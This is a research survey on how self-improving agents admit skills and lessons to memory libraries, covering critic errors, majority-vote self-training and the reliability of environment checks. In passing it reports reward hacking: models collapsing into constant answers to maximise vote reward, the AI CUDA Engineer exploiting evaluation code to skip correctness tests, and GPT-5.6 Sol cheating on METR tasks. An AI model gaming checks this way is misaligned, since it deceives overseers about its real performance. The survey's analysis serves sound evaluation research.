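Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, audited three systems that learn while they work through WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on self-contained websites. One of them, ReasoningBank, writes roughly three short lessons after every attempt. A critic labels the attempt a success or a failure, and lessons from attempts labeled successful are phrased as positive guidance. ReasoningBank stores lessons either way, so it has no gate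 in the strict sense, but it can end up recommending a mistake if the critic labels a failed attempt a success.

The researchers compared the critic's labels with the benchmark's own. The table shows averages over three runs with each of two models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Model and site | Tasks labelled successful | Share of these that had failed | Share of tasks labelled failed that had succeeded | Failures approved | Successes rejected |
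|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, shopping | 96 of 187 | 52.9% | 40.7% | 48% | 45% |
| Gemini, shop administration | 86 of 182 | 42.6% | 40.4% | 39% | 44% |
| Gemini, Reddit | 32 of 106 | 30.2% | 25.3% | 15% | 46% |
| GPT, shopping | 67 of 187 | 59.5% | 18.4% | 29% | 45% |
| GPT, shop administration | 62 of 182 | 48.1% | 25.2% | 25% | 48% |
| GPT, Reddit | 20 of 106 | 60.0% | 17.4% | 14% | 65% |

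(The paper's text describes the 52.9% and 59.5% as shares of stored entries, but its table counts tasks. Counting tasks also reproduces the agents' published success rates.)

On shopping tasks with Gemini, the critic approved 55% of successes and 48% of failures. An approval therefore multiplied the odds of success by only about 1.1, which made the label almost useless. On Reddit tasks with GPT, the critic approved only 14% of failures, but most of the attempts it approved had failed, because the agent succeeded on about a fifth of the tasks and the critic rejected two-thirds of those successes.

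The agents mentioned retrieved lessons 8 to 12 times per task on average. They mentioned at least one lesson in over 95% of tasks with Gemini and over 75% with GPT. A mention does not prove that the lesson changed what the agent did.

Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), the second system, does gate its library, writing a workflow only after a critic approves the attempt. On shopping tasks, the attempt had still failed 49.5% of the times AWM wrote a workflow with Gemini, and 52.3% with GPT. The shares were about 42% with both models on shop administration tasks, and 10.9% with Gemini and 19.1% with GPT on Reddit tasks. AWM also discards workflows that repeat an existing one, but this filter doesn't catch wrong workflows that are new. With Gemini, it cut the number of shopping workflows per run from about 106 to 37.

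Hajimiri and colleagues blame the critics' input. A critic sees the agent's written reasoning and final answer and, in some set-ups, the browser's final state. It does not see the pages visited along the way, so it can't tell whether the agent read a price on a page or made it up. They argue that a stronger model would lack the same information, and that sending it every page could cost more than the attempt itself. The cost is not a decisive objection, because a critic can instead select a few relevant screenshots or, like VeriCUA, inspect the machine afterwards.

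### Did the false labels lower the scores?

All three systems scored lower on average than a plain agent with no memory. The plain agent could take 15 steps per task instead of 10, and the extra steps used about as much compute as the other systems used on their libraries. The audit can't show whether the contaminated memories caused the lower scores, because no run used corrected labels.

The differences between sites are also inconclusive. With Gemini, ReasoningBank trailed the plain agent by 7.6 percentage points on Reddit, where its success labels were most accurate, and by only 2.3 on shopping, where they were least accurate. The plain agent's extra steps explain part of the gap. When limited to 10 steps, the plain agent did no better than ReasoningBank on shop administration and only 0.4 points better on shopping, but was still 5.4 points ahead on Reddit.

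*Hippo* later ran a comparison close to the missing run. It tested AWM and ReasoningBank on the same websites with a preview version of the same Gemini model, but gave both systems the official outcomes and the correct answers when they wrote their memories. The table shows how far each system scored above or below a plain agent with the same step limit in the same study.

| System and site | Critic's labels (Hajimiri and colleagues) | Official outcomes (*Hippo*) |
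|---|---|---|
| AWM, shopping | −4.6 | −4.2 |
| AWM, shop administration | −1.3 | −1.6 |
| AWM, Reddit | +2.2 | +2.2 |
| ReasoningBank, shopping | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| ReasoningBank, shop administration | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| ReasoningBank, Reddit | −5.4 | +4.0 |

Using the official outcomes made almost no difference for AWM. ReasoningBank did much better on only one site, the one where the critic had made the fewest false approvals. This is not a controlled test, because the two studies also differ in other ways, including the step limit (10 versus 30) and a version of ReasoningBank that compares several attempts before it writes a lesson. Still, the results suggest that false labels were not AWM's main problem.

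Vague advice may have been a bigger problem. One AWM workflow for adding up past orders amounts to opening the full order history and sending a summary. It leaves out whether the history has several pages and how to compute the total. Such a workflow is of little use even if the attempt it came from succeeded.

### A test that a broken function could pass

The third system, Agent Skill Induction (ASI), stores Python functions that bundle several clicks into one command. Its gate looks stronger because ASI tests each new function before storing it. The agent repeats the task, starting with the new function, and ASI stores the function if a critic judges that the repeat succeeded.

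If a new function breaks during its test, the agent may complete the task with ordinary clicks and get the broken function approved. With GPT on shopping tasks, 72% of new functions failed immediately in their own test, and ASI stored over half of those. With Gemini, a third failed immediately, and ASI stored about two-thirds of those. Across the two models and three sites, between 6% and 39% of all tested functions failed immediately but still entered the library.

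Many failures occurred because functions refer to buttons and fields by numbers that the browser software reassigns. A number that pointed to the right button during the first attempt may point to something else after the page reloads. Other functions worked but were too specific. One that fills in a refund form always gives the complaint "It broke after just three days of use", whatever the customer's reason.

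A stricter gate would require the function itself to finish without an error. This would catch the broken functions but not the refund form. Even with its flawed test, ASI had the highest average score of the three memory systems with every model. The reason could be the test or the difference between code and written advice.

### A false claim that a second agent confirmed

The audited libraries stored advice on how to do things, but a library can also store claims about what can't be done, which are harder to test. In *Skeptic*, Sun, Deng and colleagues (2026) followed one such claim through ASPIRE, a system in which language-model agents write programs for a robot. They ran ASPIRE in simulation, with the open model Qwen3.8-27B in every role. A worker tries its programs from 15 starting situations and may propose a lesson. A verifier, a fresh session of the same model, reads the lesson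 and tries to reproduce it. Lessons that the verifier judges sound enter a library that later workers read.

One task was to put a bottle of salad dressing into a basket. The worker's program failed from all 15 starting situations, and the worker proposed the lesson that a narrow, top-heavy bottle can't be placed there. The verifier followed the description, failed too, and judged the lesson sound. The next task in the same scene involved tomato sauce. The worker cited the lesson, and the robot succeeded in 0 of 50 test trials.

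The lesson was false, since in another run of the same system the robot put the salad dressing into the basket in 88% of trials. Repeating a procedure is a reasonable way to check that it works, but a second failure is only weak evidence that a task is impossible. Suppose the verifier always fails at impossible tasks and also fails at nine out of ten possible tasks that are hard for its model. Its failure then multiplies the odds that the task is impossible by only about 1.1.

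The stored lesson may also have hidden a simpler mistake. On the tomato-sauce task, the robot had put a red bottle into the basket, but the instruction referred to a can. The worker attributed the failure to a physical limit instead of checking which object it was supposed to move.

Sun and colleagues added a second condition for admission. The verifier must still reproduce the lesson, but the program behind it must also have succeeded from at least 8 of the 15 starting situations. A separate service calculates this from the run records, and the agents can read the library but not write to it. The salad-dressing claim, with 0 successes in 15, would have failed the new condition.

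When the researchers ran the changed system, though, the admission rule never had to block that claim. The salad-dressing program succeeded from all 15 starting situations, the library gained a working way to release the bottle, and the tomato-sauce task succeeded in all 50 trials. The workers in this version also received an event log after each failure, which included how far the gripper had closed and whether anything was between its fingers. The log helped the worker solve the first task, so the difference between 0 and 50 successes doesn't measure the effect of the admission rule.

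A separate comparison on 60 tasks isolates it better. At the end of each run, the system retries every task below 80%, with the full library available.

| Version | Success after first attempts | Success after second attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original ASPIRE | 61.3% | 70.1% |
| With the success requirement only | 54.0% | 81.3% |
| With the event log only | 72.2% | 80.8% |
| With both | 80.2% | 86.9% |

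The success requirement did not improve first attempts, and workers falsely claimed that tasks were impossible on nearly as many tasks as before (16, against an average of 19.5). But only 8 of those tasks stayed unsolved, down from 14, as one would expect if the rule kept wrong conclusions from discouraging the second attempt. The size of the benefit is uncertain because two runs of the original system differed by 13 points (63.6% and 76.6%), more than the 11 points the rule added.

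In another case, the coordinator, which assigns tasks, bypassed the gate. After a robot failed to pick up a wide plate, the coordinator wrote in the library that the grasp was infeasible and that workers on similar tasks could give up after one try. No verifier had checked this. The worker on the second attempt read the note, and the score was again 0 out of 50. In a run of the changed system, the library contained a skill for pinching a rim, learned from a bowl, and the plate task reached 98%. Later workers marked that skill as useful in 23 attempts and misleading in 2.

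It is hard to say how often false claims spread this way. The paper's main text reports that no run recorded a false conclusion passing through the library, but the appendix describes the salad-dressing claim passing through it.

Removing false claims is also not enough. In an earlier run, the robot failed every trial on seven tasks. The researchers then deleted or rewrote all claims of impossibility in its library and told workers to try three different strategies before giving up, after which the robot succeeded in 9 of 350 trials. With a library that a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, had prepared for the same tasks, it succeeded in 342. The prepared library had an advantage because it included code for those tasks, but the robot had mainly lacked good skills.

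### A lesson from an unanswerable question

Measuring success would not have prevented an error in an early version of Hippo. The agent had to find repositories with more than 100 stars that a user had contributed to. There were none, so the correct answer was "N/A" (not applicable). The model that wrote the lessons had access to that answer, and it wrote a lesson advising later agents to return N/A if no repository exceeded the threshold.

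The advice is literally correct, but it gives no way to establish that no repository qualifies. The lesson was retrieved for three related tasks, and the agent answered N/A each time, although all three had repositories to name. Each task failed in all eight attempts.

A later version produced a better lesson, which told the agent to open its list of projects, sort them by stars and check the numbers. The same three tasks then succeeded in all eight attempts. But by then the lesson writer no longer saw the correct answer, and the system no longer treated lucky successes as examples to learn from. Either change could explain the improvement. Showing that the first lesson hurt performance would require running the three tasks with no lesson.

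The benchmark's own check can accept lucky successes. For example, an agent that gives up and says nothing can pass if the correct answer is N/A. In *Hippo*, a critic reviewed 7,937 attempts that the official check had accepted and flagged 412 (5%) as lucky. In 345 of these, the agent had given no final answer. The critic flagged the highest share, 14%, on a map website. Two people reviewed a sample of the flagged attempts and confirmed 86 of the 94 on which they reached a clear verdict. A gate that relied only on the official check would have accepted such attempts.

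### Plans that succeed for the wrong reason

An agent can also misunderstand a genuine success. In *Mars*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2024) built a survival game whose rules depart from common sense. In one world, for example, mining a stone might yield wood. They tested an agent modelled on Voyager that breaks a task into steps, tries the plan, and stores it once the game confirms the task is done.

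Suppose the agent needs wood and plans to chop a tree and then mine a stone on the way back. The stone yields the wood, the game correctly reports success, and the library gains a plan that starts with a useless step. An agent that reuses the plan where there are trees but no stones will get nothing. (The example is invented, but the rule comes from the game.)

Tang and colleagues suspect that this kind of misunderstanding hurt their agent. In a world with altered rules for gathering and building, it earned an average reward of 1.5, while an agent that had no library and chose one action at a time earned 5.0. In the ordinary game the two were about equal, at 8.0 and 7.7. The researchers argue that the agent had little to help it work out why a plan had succeeded, because the library kept only successful plans. When they had it write down the likely rules of the game after every step of a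 plan, including failed ones, its reward rose to 5.6.

The library may not be the cause, since the researchers also point out that planning several steps ahead is less flexible than choosing one action at a time. The pattern also didn't hold in two other worlds that combined altered gathering rules with one other change, where the agent with the library did slightly better than the one without.

### How current systems admit skills

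The surveys disagree on how to classify Voyager's gate. Many other gates are as hard to classify because they combine several kinds of evidence. ASI, for example, runs the new function but uses a critic to judge whether the run succeeded. The table groups some of these gates by the evidence they use.

| Evidence for a skill | Example | What can still get in |
|---|---|---|
| A test run of the skill | ASI calls a new function at the start of a repeated task | A function that breaks while the agent finishes the task another way |
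| A critic's verdict on the attempt | AWM writes a workflow after a critic approves | A failure that doesn't show in the critic's input |
| Success measured by the environment | Skeptic requires 8 successes from 15 starting situations | A procedure that works for a different reason than the one recorded |
| Results on later tasks | FlowEvo compares tasks with and without the skill | Any skill, until enough results have come in |

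Under staged admission, new skills start out as tentative or quarantined and can lose full status after gaining it, so the decision uses both early and late evidence. PSN's check on three recent tasks is quick but noisy, because an agent that normally completes 80% of its tasks will fail at least one of any three about half the time, even if the new skill does no harm.

Removing skills seems to matter more as a library grows. In *Hippo*, agents worked through a long series of programming tasks, and both AWM and ReasoningBank ended up doing worse than an agent with no memory. After 400 tasks, AWM had 270 entries and ReasoningBank had 665. Hippo had 83, because it compares each new lesson with similar old ones and deletes any that the new one replaces. It completed 82% of unseen tasks, compared with 66% for a version that only added lessons. Bad lessons could explain these results, but so could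 crowding, since useful entries are harder to find among hundreds of others.

How a system revises old entries also affects its success rate. On the websites, the version of Hippo that only added lessons succeeded on 70.1% of tasks, and the full version on 72.9%. A version that could also edit and merge old entries fell to 54.6%, below the 64.2% of an agent with no memory. A system that demotes or replaces whole skills may therefore be safer than one that keeps rewriting them.

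Skeptic's strict success requirement also rules out lessons from programs that mostly fail, including some useful ones. In one case from *Hippo*, an agent failed all eight attempts to work out how much a customer had spent on food, because it missed some items and part of the shipping costs. The resulting lesson was to check complete orders and include shipping. With that lesson, the agent succeeded in all eight attempts at a similar question about home decoration, compared with none without memory. The lesson didn't help on a third question. Across 183 tasks that used lessons from entirely failed batches, success rose by an average of 3.3 points, compared with 23 points for lessons from batches that had mostly succeeded. The critic that diagnosed the failures could see the correct answers, so an agent working without them would probably gain less.

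## Whether self-improvement needs a reliable environment signal

The memory systems in the audits mostly relied on critics because they had no official verdict on the agent's work. Some researchers argue that an agent in that position cannot keep improving. The argument has three premises:

1. An agent improves only if something selects better skills over worse ones.
2. An agent that judges its own work repeats, as a judge, the errors it made while working.
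3. Only evidence from outside the agent can correct errors that it makes in both roles.

If all three are true, lasting self-improvement needs a reliable signal from the environment. *Grounded Scaling* (2026), a position paper, takes a similar view of AI agents in general. It argues that models can produce unlimited text, but outside checks on whether that text is true have become scarce. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) supports this with an experiment on recovering a hidden rule from data. A system that trained only on its own conclusions stayed at about 54% accuracy, while one that also received outside checks on randomly chosen cases reached 99%.

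### Rewriting skills with no selection

In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when nothing selects between versions of a skill. They had a model find problems in skills written by human experts and improve each one. The model saw only the skill and a one-sentence topic, with no task, test run or judge. Each new version replaced the last, for thirty rounds. An agent running on the same model then used the skills on tasks that a program could grade.

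On SkillsBench, a set of 87 tasks in fields such as finance and software engineering, the average pass rate of six models fell by 7.1 percentage points after one rewrite of their skills, 10.9 after five and 14.6 after thirty. Every model lost at least 10 points. On two sets of single-step questions, one on logic and one on medical calculations, the models ended up doing no better with the rewritten skills than with no skill.

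To find out what was lost, Guo and colleagues split each original skill into items, such as list entries, paragraphs and blocks of code. They also had each model write ten skills on the same topic without seeing the expert's version. If none of the ten contained an item, they counted it as knowledge only the expert had supplied. After thirty rounds, the models had kept mainly what they would have written anyway. Of the items that appeared in all ten skills, 84.2% survived, compared with 23.1% of the items only the expert had supplied.

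The researchers then put lost items back into the final versions.

| Tasks | Original skill | After 30 rewrites | Other lost items restored | Expert-only items restored | All lost items restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 40.2% | 25.7% | 30.1% | 34.5% | 35.8% |
| Logic questions | 86.2% | 71.4% | 75.0% | 80.4% | 80.6% |
| Medical calculations | 89.7% | 78.7% | 80.0% | 83.1% | 84.4% |

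On SkillsBench, restoring the expert-only items recovered twice as much as restoring the other lost items. The researchers had first removed sentences that contradicted the originals. That removal may explain part of both gains, but it can't explain the difference between them, because both versions started from the same cleaned text.

These results support the premise that improvement needs selection, but they don't test a gate that relies on the agent's own judgement, because no version could be rejected. Even a gate that rejected every rewrite would have preserved the original skills.

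The same study reports an exception to the premise. Guo and colleagues left the experts' text unchanged, marked the items that the model would not have written, and added an instruction to follow them closely. This raised the SkillsBench pass rate by an average of 4.8 points without any feedback or selection. The size of the effect is uncertain because, on 87 tasks, the gains ranged from one extra task to eleven, and four of the six models gained three or fewer. The method also only helps an agent use knowledge that an expert has already supplied, and gives it no way to find more.

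### How much models share their errors

The critic experiments could not tell whether critics approved failures because they shared the agent's mistaken beliefs or because they were bad at the task. A more direct approach is to compare the errors in many answers to the same question. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) did this with rough numerical estimates. If the errors of any two answers have correlation ρ, then N answers contain as much independent information as

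N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

answers with unrelated errors. Thirty answers from one small model were typically worth only 1.08 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.92. Thirty answers from different models did little better. Their errors had a correlation of 0.59, so they were worth 1.65 independent answers.

The same problem occurs with multiple-choice questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

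Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes. Using a critic from another provider may not help much either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider.

But most of these studies measured errors in answering questions. A critic evaluates finished work, and recognising a good solution can be much easier than producing one.

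### When checking is easier than solving

Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. One example is the Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. Finding one may mean trying a huge number of routes, but checking a proposed route takes a single pass. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), language models learned to check such routes accurately even though they could not produce them. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies similar reasoning to chains of deduction, where the solver has to find a whole sequence of steps that leads to the conclusion, while the checker only has to check that each step follows.

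Factual questions often lack this advantage. A critic without a reference book needs the same knowledge as the agent to check the year a treaty was signed. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes an earlier study that found no gap on a set of factual questions. It attributes that result to facts the model already covered well and argues that a gap can exist for other facts, so the matter is unsettled.

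An early experiment fits the idea that models need more outside help to correct facts. In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) had language models criticise and correct their own answers, with and without tools. The tool for factual questions was a search engine, and the tool for mathematics was a program that runs code. The table shows the average improvement over the first answer, calculated from their results on three question sets of each kind. Factual answers are scored by their overlap with the correct answer.

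| Model and questions | Gain with tools | Gain without tools |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, factual questions | 7.7 points | 2.3 points |
| ChatGPT, mathematics | 7.0 points | 5.5 points |
| text-davinci-003, factual questions | 5.6 points | 0.0 points |
| text-davinci-003, mathematics | 7.3 points | 5.1 points |

Without tools, the models kept most of their gains on mathematics but little or none of their gains on facts. The difference between mathematics and facts matters more than the exact numbers, because the models are old and most of the gain on mathematics came from one set of questions about tables.

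The second premise is therefore too broad. An agent is most likely to repeat its errors as a judge when judging requires the same knowledge as doing the work. The limit on a critic's competence in the gate experiments applies only to this kind of judging, because it assumes that the critic grades an answer by solving the problem itself.

### Rewards from a majority vote

Some methods check an answer by whether the agent's attempts agree. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question in 30% of its attempts. If the rest are spread evenly over seven wrong answers, each wrong answer gets 10%, and a vote will usually pick the right one. If 40% of the attempts give the same wrong answer, the vote will usually pick that one, and extra attempts make this more likely.

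*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) turns this into a rule. If no wrong answer accounts for more than 1/L of the wrong attempts, the most common answer must be right when it accounts for more than 1/L of all the model's attempts. This assumes enough attempts to measure the shares accurately. On questions where the most common answer was wrong, the median value of L was between 1.33 and 1.50 across models. A threshold based on these medians would be 67% to 75% agreement, but it would not guarantee correctness on questions where L is below the median. No measure of agreement can reveal an error when every attempt gives the same wrong answer. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) calls this limit the shared-error floor.

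Even so, a model can learn a great deal from majority votes among its own answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model by reinforcement learning. The model wrote 32 solutions to each question and was rewarded for each one that matched the most common answer. On two of three training sets, it did about as well at its peak as a model trained on the correct answers. On the third, it improved for roughly 400 to 600 steps, reached about three-quarters of the final performance of a model trained on correct answers, and then collapsed.

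The reward rose sharply during the collapse because the model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. Its attempts at each question therefore all agreed, which earns the maximum reward. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found the same kind of exploitation in a smaller model. That model correctly worked out that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. All its other attempts also gave 0, so each earned full reward. Shafayat and colleagues could avoid the collapse by stopping early, but they recommend using a small set of questions with known answers to choose the stopping point reliably.

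Voting also tends to reinforce whatever the model already prefers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) analyses rewards that come from the model itself, including votes and confidence measures, and concludes that they all sharpen its initial preferences. Training with these rewards could still avoid collapse on small, specialised sets of questions.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, examined how a question settles on one answer when a model trains on it repeatedly. In the simplest version of their theory, two answers start out close together. The probability that the second-placed answer wins is the probability that a standard normal random number exceeds

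g / (s√η),

where g is the leader's initial advantage in the model's internal scores, s measures the randomness of the votes, and η is the effective size of each training step. A small lead or large steps therefore give chance a bigger role. In one of their examples, the second-placed answer wins 30% of the time. Once an answer reached a probability of 95%, the outcome was effectively permanent. In the runs that continued for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 questions that had reached this point later switched to another answer.

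### How wrong votes can still improve a model

Training a model on its own majority votes can still correct some of the majority's errors. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way for 20 steps, then tested it on 134 hard mathematics problems that were almost entirely absent from its training data. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After training, it was right on 13 of those 66 and had become wrong on about 3 of the other 68.

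Wilson and colleagues attribute this to the way training combines questions. Each step adds up the changes computed from 256 questions and applies the total to one set of weights. In their measurements, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Wrong votes on different questions pushed the weights in unrelated directions and mostly cancelled out, while correct votes pushed in a common direction and added up. If 100 pushes are equal in size, their total is about 10 times the size of one push when their directions are unrelated, and 100 times when they share a direction.

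To test this explanation, the researchers flipped some of the correct labels and compared the direction of the resulting update with the original. On their scale, 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Flipping 20% of the labels at random left the similarity at 1, within the margin of error, but flipping the same share with a rule that favoured short wrong answers over long correct ones reduced it to 0.29. When the rule flipped about 31% of the labels, the update pointed away from the correct direction. The earlier studies of noisy checkers also found that systematic errors did much more damage than random ones.

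The model still improved more when trained on correct answers than on votes. On a set of 500 problems, training on votes raised the accuracy of a single attempt by 23.7 points, and training on correct answers raised it by 26.2. The gap was larger for a majority vote over 64 attempts, whose accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with training on votes and to 84.5% with training on correct answers. Training on votes mostly made the model give its usual answer more consistently.

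A skill library is unlikely to benefit from this cancelling. Wrong votes cancel because every question changes the same weights, but a library stores each skill separately. If it admits a faulty booking procedure, sound procedures for other tasks won't reduce the fault, and an agent that retrieves the faulty one will follow it as written. None of these voting experiments stored skills, so they don't show that a library could improve through agreement alone.

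### How much outside evidence an agent needs

The premise that only outside evidence can correct shared errors has firmer support when the agent's own evidence looks the same for good and bad work. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) gives a bound for gates that see only what the agent can see. In terms of the earlier pass rates, t for sound candidates and f for unsound ones, it is

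t − f ≤ D.

Suppose an agent writes its own tests, and the probability of anything it can observe differs by at most 10 percentage points between sound and unsound skills. A gate that passes 90% of sound skills must then pass at least 80% of unsound ones. Adding critics doesn't help if they all look at the same evidence.

The bound doesn't show how large D is in practice, and outside evidence doesn't have to arrive continually. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) gives the example of a person who privately chooses one of two goals. If the agent's observations are the same under both goals, it can't work out the choice by reasoning. Once the person reveals the goal, the agent may need no further help.

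### Reading the environment without an official verdict

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify by Doing*, tested agents that had no benchmark scores or reference answers. Their system runs a worker and an evaluator on the same language model and can revise the instructions of both during a task. The evaluator uses tools to inspect the results. In one budget task, the evaluator first checked only whether a spreadsheet had the right labels. After a revision, it read the figures in the cells so that the system could recompute the totals.

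The system makes two attempts in each of three rounds. It adopts a change to the worker only if the changed worker's own output wins its comparisons, which present the outputs in both orders. The table compares the result with three alternatives. The score for the professional documents measures quality.

| Tasks | One attempt | Best of six, chosen by the initial evaluator | Worker and evaluator both revised | Search guided by benchmark scores |
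|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business workflows | 22.3% | 31.2% | 37.0% | 42.6% |
| Banking support | 35.1% | 40.5% | 49.5% | 56.4% |
| Professional documents | 70.8% | 76.8% | 82.4% | 83.6% |

Without benchmark scores, the system achieved about two-thirds to nine-tenths of the gain that the other search achieved with them. The two used different search methods, so the comparison is rough. Simply making six attempts and choosing one accounted for a large part of the gain, and more than half on business workflows.

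On business workflows, the system rejected 89.3% of the changes that would have made the worker's output worse. Excluding ties, 77.6% of the changes it accepted were improvements and 22.4% were harmful. That filter is useful within one task, but in a permanent library, later tasks would inherit the harmful changes.

This experiment is a weaker objection to the argument than it first seems, because the agent still received signals from its environment even without an official verdict. The evaluator reads files and the saved state of applications, much as Voyager's critic read the state of the game. A version that couldn't make new inspections reached 34.3% on business workflows, but it could still read the record of each attempt, which would include what the applications had returned.

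The evaluator still made mistakes. In one finance task, it treated a file's timestamp as a business date and chose a failing output. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the worker and evaluator may misread the same evidence. Their system resets after every task, so the experiment doesn't show whether such mistakes would build up.

### A judge trained on correct scores

*JET* (Teng, Cai and An, 2026) used true scores to develop a judge, then withheld them while an agent improved on new tasks. The judge is a program that combines ordinary code with a call to a language model. Another model repeatedly rewrote the judge so that its scores came closer to the true ones on clothing purchases in WebShop, the simulated online shop. The researchers then froze the judge and used it to guide changes to an agent that shopped for garden supplies, cosmetics, electronics and groceries.

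The agent went through 40 rounds of changes. The table shows the average score on 500 shopping tasks used during those rounds and on new tasks from the same departments. Each figure is an average of five runs.

| What guided the changes | Before | After | New tasks | New tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model that proposed the changes | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 24.8% |
| A judge with a fixed rubric | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 37.2% |
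| The judge developed on clothing tasks | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 50.6% |

The score doubled even when the proposing model judged its own changes, so improvement did not require true labels. The model could, however, read what the shop returned. The trained judge did even better, though it received no correct scores for the new departments.

That judge was trained on 500 labelled clothing tasks, and another 300 were used to select the final version. WebShop calculates scores the same way across departments. After training, the judge's ordinary code predicted scores about as accurately without its language model as with it, which suggests the code had captured much of the scoring rule. Teng and colleagues did not test whether such a judge would still work if the standard of success changed.

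The judge helped mainly because its better scores and advice guided the search to better candidates. Always picking the best program produced under the fixed rubric would have raised the average score only from 0.697 to 0.705, well below 0.780. A gate that only accepts or rejects finished skills would miss much of this benefit.

In a second task, a program had to push a T-shaped block onto a target. The judge could calculate the exact score from the positions of the block and the target, yet the final programs covered only 77% of the target on average. These were the best programs the search had found, so a perfect judge could not have chosen better ones. A reliable signal is not enough for unlimited improvement, because the agent must also find better candidates.

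### When the environment's own check fails

Environment signals, which the argument treats as a remedy for self-judging, usually depend on tests or scoring rules that people write, and these can be wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models had often failed to solve in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real software bugs and tests grade the result. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The share among all 500 problems may be lower, since OpenAI chose ones that models found difficult, but these 82 alone make up 16% of the benchmark. An agent that used such tests to decide which skills to keep would discard sound ones, however often it retried.

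Other checks can be bypassed. In 2025, Sakana AI presented its AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to write and repeatedly improve programs for graphics chips. The company later acknowledged that the system had found a weakness in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the correctness test. The system reuses earlier programs from an archive, so any program that entered the archive this way could have served as an example for later ones.

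Cheating can also make a measurement almost meaningless. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In June 2026, its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

A check can also be accurate and secure but too narrow. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that, in the most general setting, no gate can both reject every change that isn't an improvement and accept every change that is. Designers can get such guarantees by limiting the tests and the number of proposed changes, but the guarantees then apply only to the score on those tests. A series of accepted changes can raise that score while the agent's true performance falls. For example, an agent could become better at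 the ten websites in its tests while losing skills it needs on others.

### Four meanings of "reliable"

These failures differ enough that a single word for them is misleading. A reliable check could have any of four properties.

| Property | What it means | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The check is usually right about what it examines | SWE-bench Verified tests that reject correct solutions |
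| Independence | The check does not repeat the agent's errors | Models that choose the same wrong answer to a legal question |
| Coverage | The check examines everything that matters | Unit tests with only whole numbers, which miss a fault with decimals |
| Resistance to tampering | The agent cannot change or bypass the check | The AI CUDA Engineer's evaluation code |

A check can have some of these properties without the others. A gate that the agent can't write to, which Bhardwaj and colleagues call independent, resists tampering but may still rely on the same mistaken assumptions as the agent. A database query may be accurate and impossible to alter but miss an unwanted purchase because it covers only one order.

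Of accuracy, independence, coverage and resistance to tampering, high accuracy seems the easiest to do without. Models learned from rewards with many random errors, as long as good work received more approval than bad work on average. A lack of independence or coverage is more harmful because the same faults pass every time. Resistance to tampering matters more as the agent makes more attempts, or trains for longer, against the same check.

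The claim that self-improvement needs a reliable environment signal is false if a reliable signal means a correct official verdict on every attempt. Agents improved in the *Verify by Doing* experiments and in JET without such verdicts on the tasks at hand. The claim is also too strong if it requires outside evidence at every step, since a model can check some kinds of work better than it can produce them, and votes on many questions can correct some errors in a model's weights.

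The claim that self-improvement needs a reliable environment signal holds in a narrower form. To keep improving its skill library, an agent needs evidence that distinguishes sound skills from unsound ones, including unsound ones it would approve itself. If its own checks can't supply that evidence, the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as labelled examples, an expert's document or the state of the environment. It can contain random errors, but it must cover the faults that matter, and the agent must not be able to bypass it.

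The logic behind this version is stronger than the experimental support for the word "keep". The successful experiments were short: three rounds per task in *Verify by Doing*, 40 rounds in JET and 20 training steps in the work by Wilson and colleagues. None of them followed a growing library over many different tasks. In the longer voting experiment by Shafayat and colleagues, training on one dataset collapsed after hundreds of steps of improvement, so early gains are weak evidence that an agent can improve indefinitely on its own judgement.
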